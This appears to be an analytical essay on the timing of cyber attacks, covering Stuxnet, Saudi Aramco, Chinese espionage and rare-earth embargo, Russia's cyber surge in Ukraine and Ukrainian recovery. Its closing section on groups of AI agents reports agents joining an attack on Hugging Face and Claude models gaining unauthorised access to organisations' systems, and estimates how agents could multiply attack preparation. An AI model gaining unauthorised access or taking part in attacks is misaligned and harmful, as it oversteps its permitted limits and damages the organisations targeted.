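The Stuxnet program sabotaged Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz, temporarily disabling about 1,000 of its 5,000 centrifuges. Axelrod and Iliev think it probably had low persistence, because it relied on four previously unknown flaws. Its stealth was high, since it damaged the machines gradually and went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were also high, because delaying Iran mattered most before it could build a weapon. All three conditions favour early use, and Stuxnet was apparently used early.

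The low persistence is uncertain, because the same article cites evidence that other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of flaws in two web browsers over three years. At that rate, four unrelated flaws would have about a 93 to 96 per cent chance of all remaining undiscovered for a year. The flaws Stuxnet exploited were not in browsers, however, and its makers may have expected a lower chance.

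Iran's later attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and cleaned up within four days. Such low stealth would normally favour waiting, but Axelrod and Iliev suggest that Iran felt an urgent need to show that it was not passive. China's industrial espionage was routine and continued even when the stakes were modest. Axelrod and Iliev attribute this to low persistence or to high stealth against careless targets, some of which took years to notice.

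The article's fourth case is economic. In 2010 China stopped exporting rare-earth metals while Japan was holding a Chinese fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers, so China could not use the same threat again. The threat had high persistence and low stealth, and the article concludes that China should have saved it for a more important dispute.

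These cases illustrate the model but barely test it, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated the stakes, stealth and persistence after the event and could treat a decision that did not fit the model as the attacker's mistake.

### Russia's opening surge against Ukraine

Russia began its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 with a surge of cyber attacks. About an hour before its troops crossed the border, Russian hackers disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network, cutting off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The blackout that many Western commentators had expected did not happen, according to the Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025).

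Microsoft's *An overview of Russia's cyberattack activity in Ukraine* (2022) lists 22 organisations affected by destructive attacks, which erase data or disable systems, in the week from 23 February and only 15 more by 8 April. Bateman's *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022) shows that Microsoft's later figures fell to about one a week from mid-April to late June and almost none in August and September, then rose slightly in October. The security company Mandiant counted attacks instead of organisations and found a similar decline, from five in the first week to fewer than one a week afterwards.

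The opening attacks were clearly timed to support the invasion, but it is less clear whether they helped. A senior Ukrainian cyber official first described the loss of Viasat as a huge blow to communications, then said the military had used it only as a backup. Bateman considers it plausible but unconfirmed that the attack worsened front-line communications, because Russian jamming was already disrupting them.

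There is little evidence that cyber attacks were closely timed with missile attacks after the first day. Microsoft's *The hybrid war in Ukraine* described cyber attacks as "sometimes directly timed" with military operations. But the accompanying report says that they rarely came immediately before military attacks, and that cyber and military forces may have been pursuing the same priorities independently. Microsoft also compared where the two kinds of attack were concentrated. By Bateman's count, they matched in 15 regions and differed in nine. If a match and a mismatch were equally likely, at least 15 matches would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

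Bateman's best example after the invasion is from 11 March, when a destructive cyber attack hit a government agency in Dnipro on the day of the first major Russian air strikes there. In October 2022 destructive cyber attacks resumed as Russia intensified its missile and drone strikes on the power system. None of the five cyber incidents Microsoft cited appears to have targeted energy companies, so the two campaigns may have followed the same general schedule without being closely coordinated.

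The decline after the first week also suggests that software attacks can take considerable effort. Copying a program is easy, but getting it into a well-chosen network can take months. Microsoft found Russian groups preparing for the conflict as early as March 2021, and says the main destructive program of 23 February needed labour-intensive preparation for each target. Russia introduced four new destructive programs in the first week and none between early April and late June. Bateman concludes that Russia could sustain, for weeks at most, the pace needed to influence a war of this size.

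He suggests that armed forces with limited cyber capacity may have to attack in short, intense bursts with recovery periods in between, much like the pulses that Arquilla and Ronfeldt describe. During the first four months, Russia carried out 3,654 missile strikes and about 50 destructive cyber attacks, and he judges that the average missile strike did more for its campaign than the average cyber attack.

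Ukraine's national response team, CERT-UA, handled about 3,000 cyber incidents in the first half of 2025, up from 2,580 in the previous six months, according to Schwartz (2025), *Ukrainian defenders report rise in Russian cyberattacks*. UNN's *No critical cyber incidents recorded in Ukraine by the end of 2025* reports that low-level incidents fell by 87 per cent and high-level ones by 17 per cent in the second half of the year, and that there were no critical ones.

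The fall does not necessarily mean the danger had passed. UNN's *Hackers are changing tactics and moving to long-term system access* describes attackers switching from quick thefts to lasting access. Hidden intrusions do not appear in the count until someone finds them.

### Recovery and prevention

In *Russian Cyber Onslaught was Blunted by Ukrainian Cyber Resilience, not Merely Security* (2024), Kott, Dubynskyi and colleagues argue that Ukraine limited the damage mainly by recovering quickly. Starlink satellite terminals began to arrive four days after the Viasat attack. Telephone customers could switch to another operator when their own failed, and government bodies and companies moved data to servers abroad. In March 2022 the telecommunications company Ukrtelecom lost 87 per cent of its connectivity but restored it within 15 hours. Kyivstar, another large operator, took about a week to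 recover from a more destructive attack in December 2023.

Part of Ukrtelecom's loss of service was deliberate. Bateman notes that the company restricted service to most private and business customers to protect the connections of the military and critical infrastructure. Air defenders ration interceptors in a similar way when they protect some targets and leave others exposed.

Fast recovery can greatly reduce the harm from cyber attacks. Suppose ten successful attacks a year each cause a five-day outage, so a network loses 50 days of service. Preventing half of the attacks would reduce the loss to 25 days, while restoring service within half a day each time would reduce it to five. Recovery also helps when an attack uses an unknown flaw, which the defender could not have repaired beforehand. But it works best when attacks come one at a time, because if several networks fail together, fewer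 remain to carry the traffic.

Fast recovery clearly shortened some outages, but it is harder to establish that it mattered more than prevention. Kott's co-authors include Ukraine's deputy minister for cybersecurity, and they do not estimate what would have happened without each measure. They also acknowledge that prevention had an important success in April 2022, when Ukrainian defenders stopped an attack on electrical substations that could have cut power to about two million people. Bateman gives considerable weight to Russia's limited capacity, which would have reduced the damage even if Ukraine had recovered more slowly.

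### Groups of AI agents

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR, which evaluates AI systems. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, lists three incidents reported by Anthropic in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to several organisations' systems. CERT-EU's summary does not describe those models as working together, so the incidents are evidence of autonomous action but not of coordination.

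None of these incidents allows a comparison between agents attacking together and the same number attacking in turn. They also came to light largely because AI companies reported on their own models, so they are weak evidence of how often criminals or governments use groups of agents.

Agents could affect timing most by reducing the human labour needed for each attack, which limited Russia's campaign. Suppose a specialist needs ten days to prepare an attack on one organisation. A team of 20 would need 11 days to prepare attacks on 22 organisations, the number hit in the first week of the invasion. If 200 agents could each work as well as a specialist, they would need little more than a day. The attacker could then repeat the surge almost daily, unless defenders used automation to find and repair flaws faster.

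But agents that run on the same model can all fail from the same cause, and if they all run on one company's computers, that company can shut them down together.
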